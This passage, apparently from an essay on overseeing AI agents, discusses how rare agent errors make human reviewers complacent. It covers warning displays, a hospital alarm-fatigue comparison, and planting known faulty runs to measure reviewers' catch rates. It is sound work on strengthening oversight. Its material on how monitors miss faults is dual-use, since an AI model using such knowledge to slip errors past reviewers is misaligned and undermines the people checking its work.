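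If an agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of 500 and an overseer reviews 50 runs a day, a mistake will come up about every ten working days. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes, one will come up about twice a year, after the overseer has approved some 5,000 good runs. The new model is safer, but the overseer may be more likely to miss each mistake it makes.

A good layout can reduce the need for constant attention. If a warning stays on the screen until someone deals with it, an overseer who looks away for a minute can still catch it. A summary of what has changed since they last looked would help overseers returning from another task. Software could also show the evidence for each warning beside it, so that people can check it in seconds and are less tempted to skip the check.

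The layout of a display can't make operators look at it or give them a reason to expect a fault. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) describes hospital stations that display dozens of measurements from several patients. An emergency nearby can take up all the staff, leaving nobody to monitor the rest of the unit. The hospital then needs another person, or an alarm that reaches someone elsewhere, rather than a better arrangement of the measurements.

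Making faults less rare addresses complacency more directly. An organisation could plant one faulty run a day among the 50 and tell overseers that it does so, but not which run is faulty. This would give them a reason to keep looking and would also measure how well they catch faults. The measurement would be rough for any one person. An overseer who caught 15 of 20 planted faults in a month would have a catch rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. For a team of ten with the same rate, the interval would be about 68% to 81%, narrow enough to detect a large decline after a change of display. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, or overseers would learn to recognise them and the catch rate would be a poor measure of how well they find real faults.
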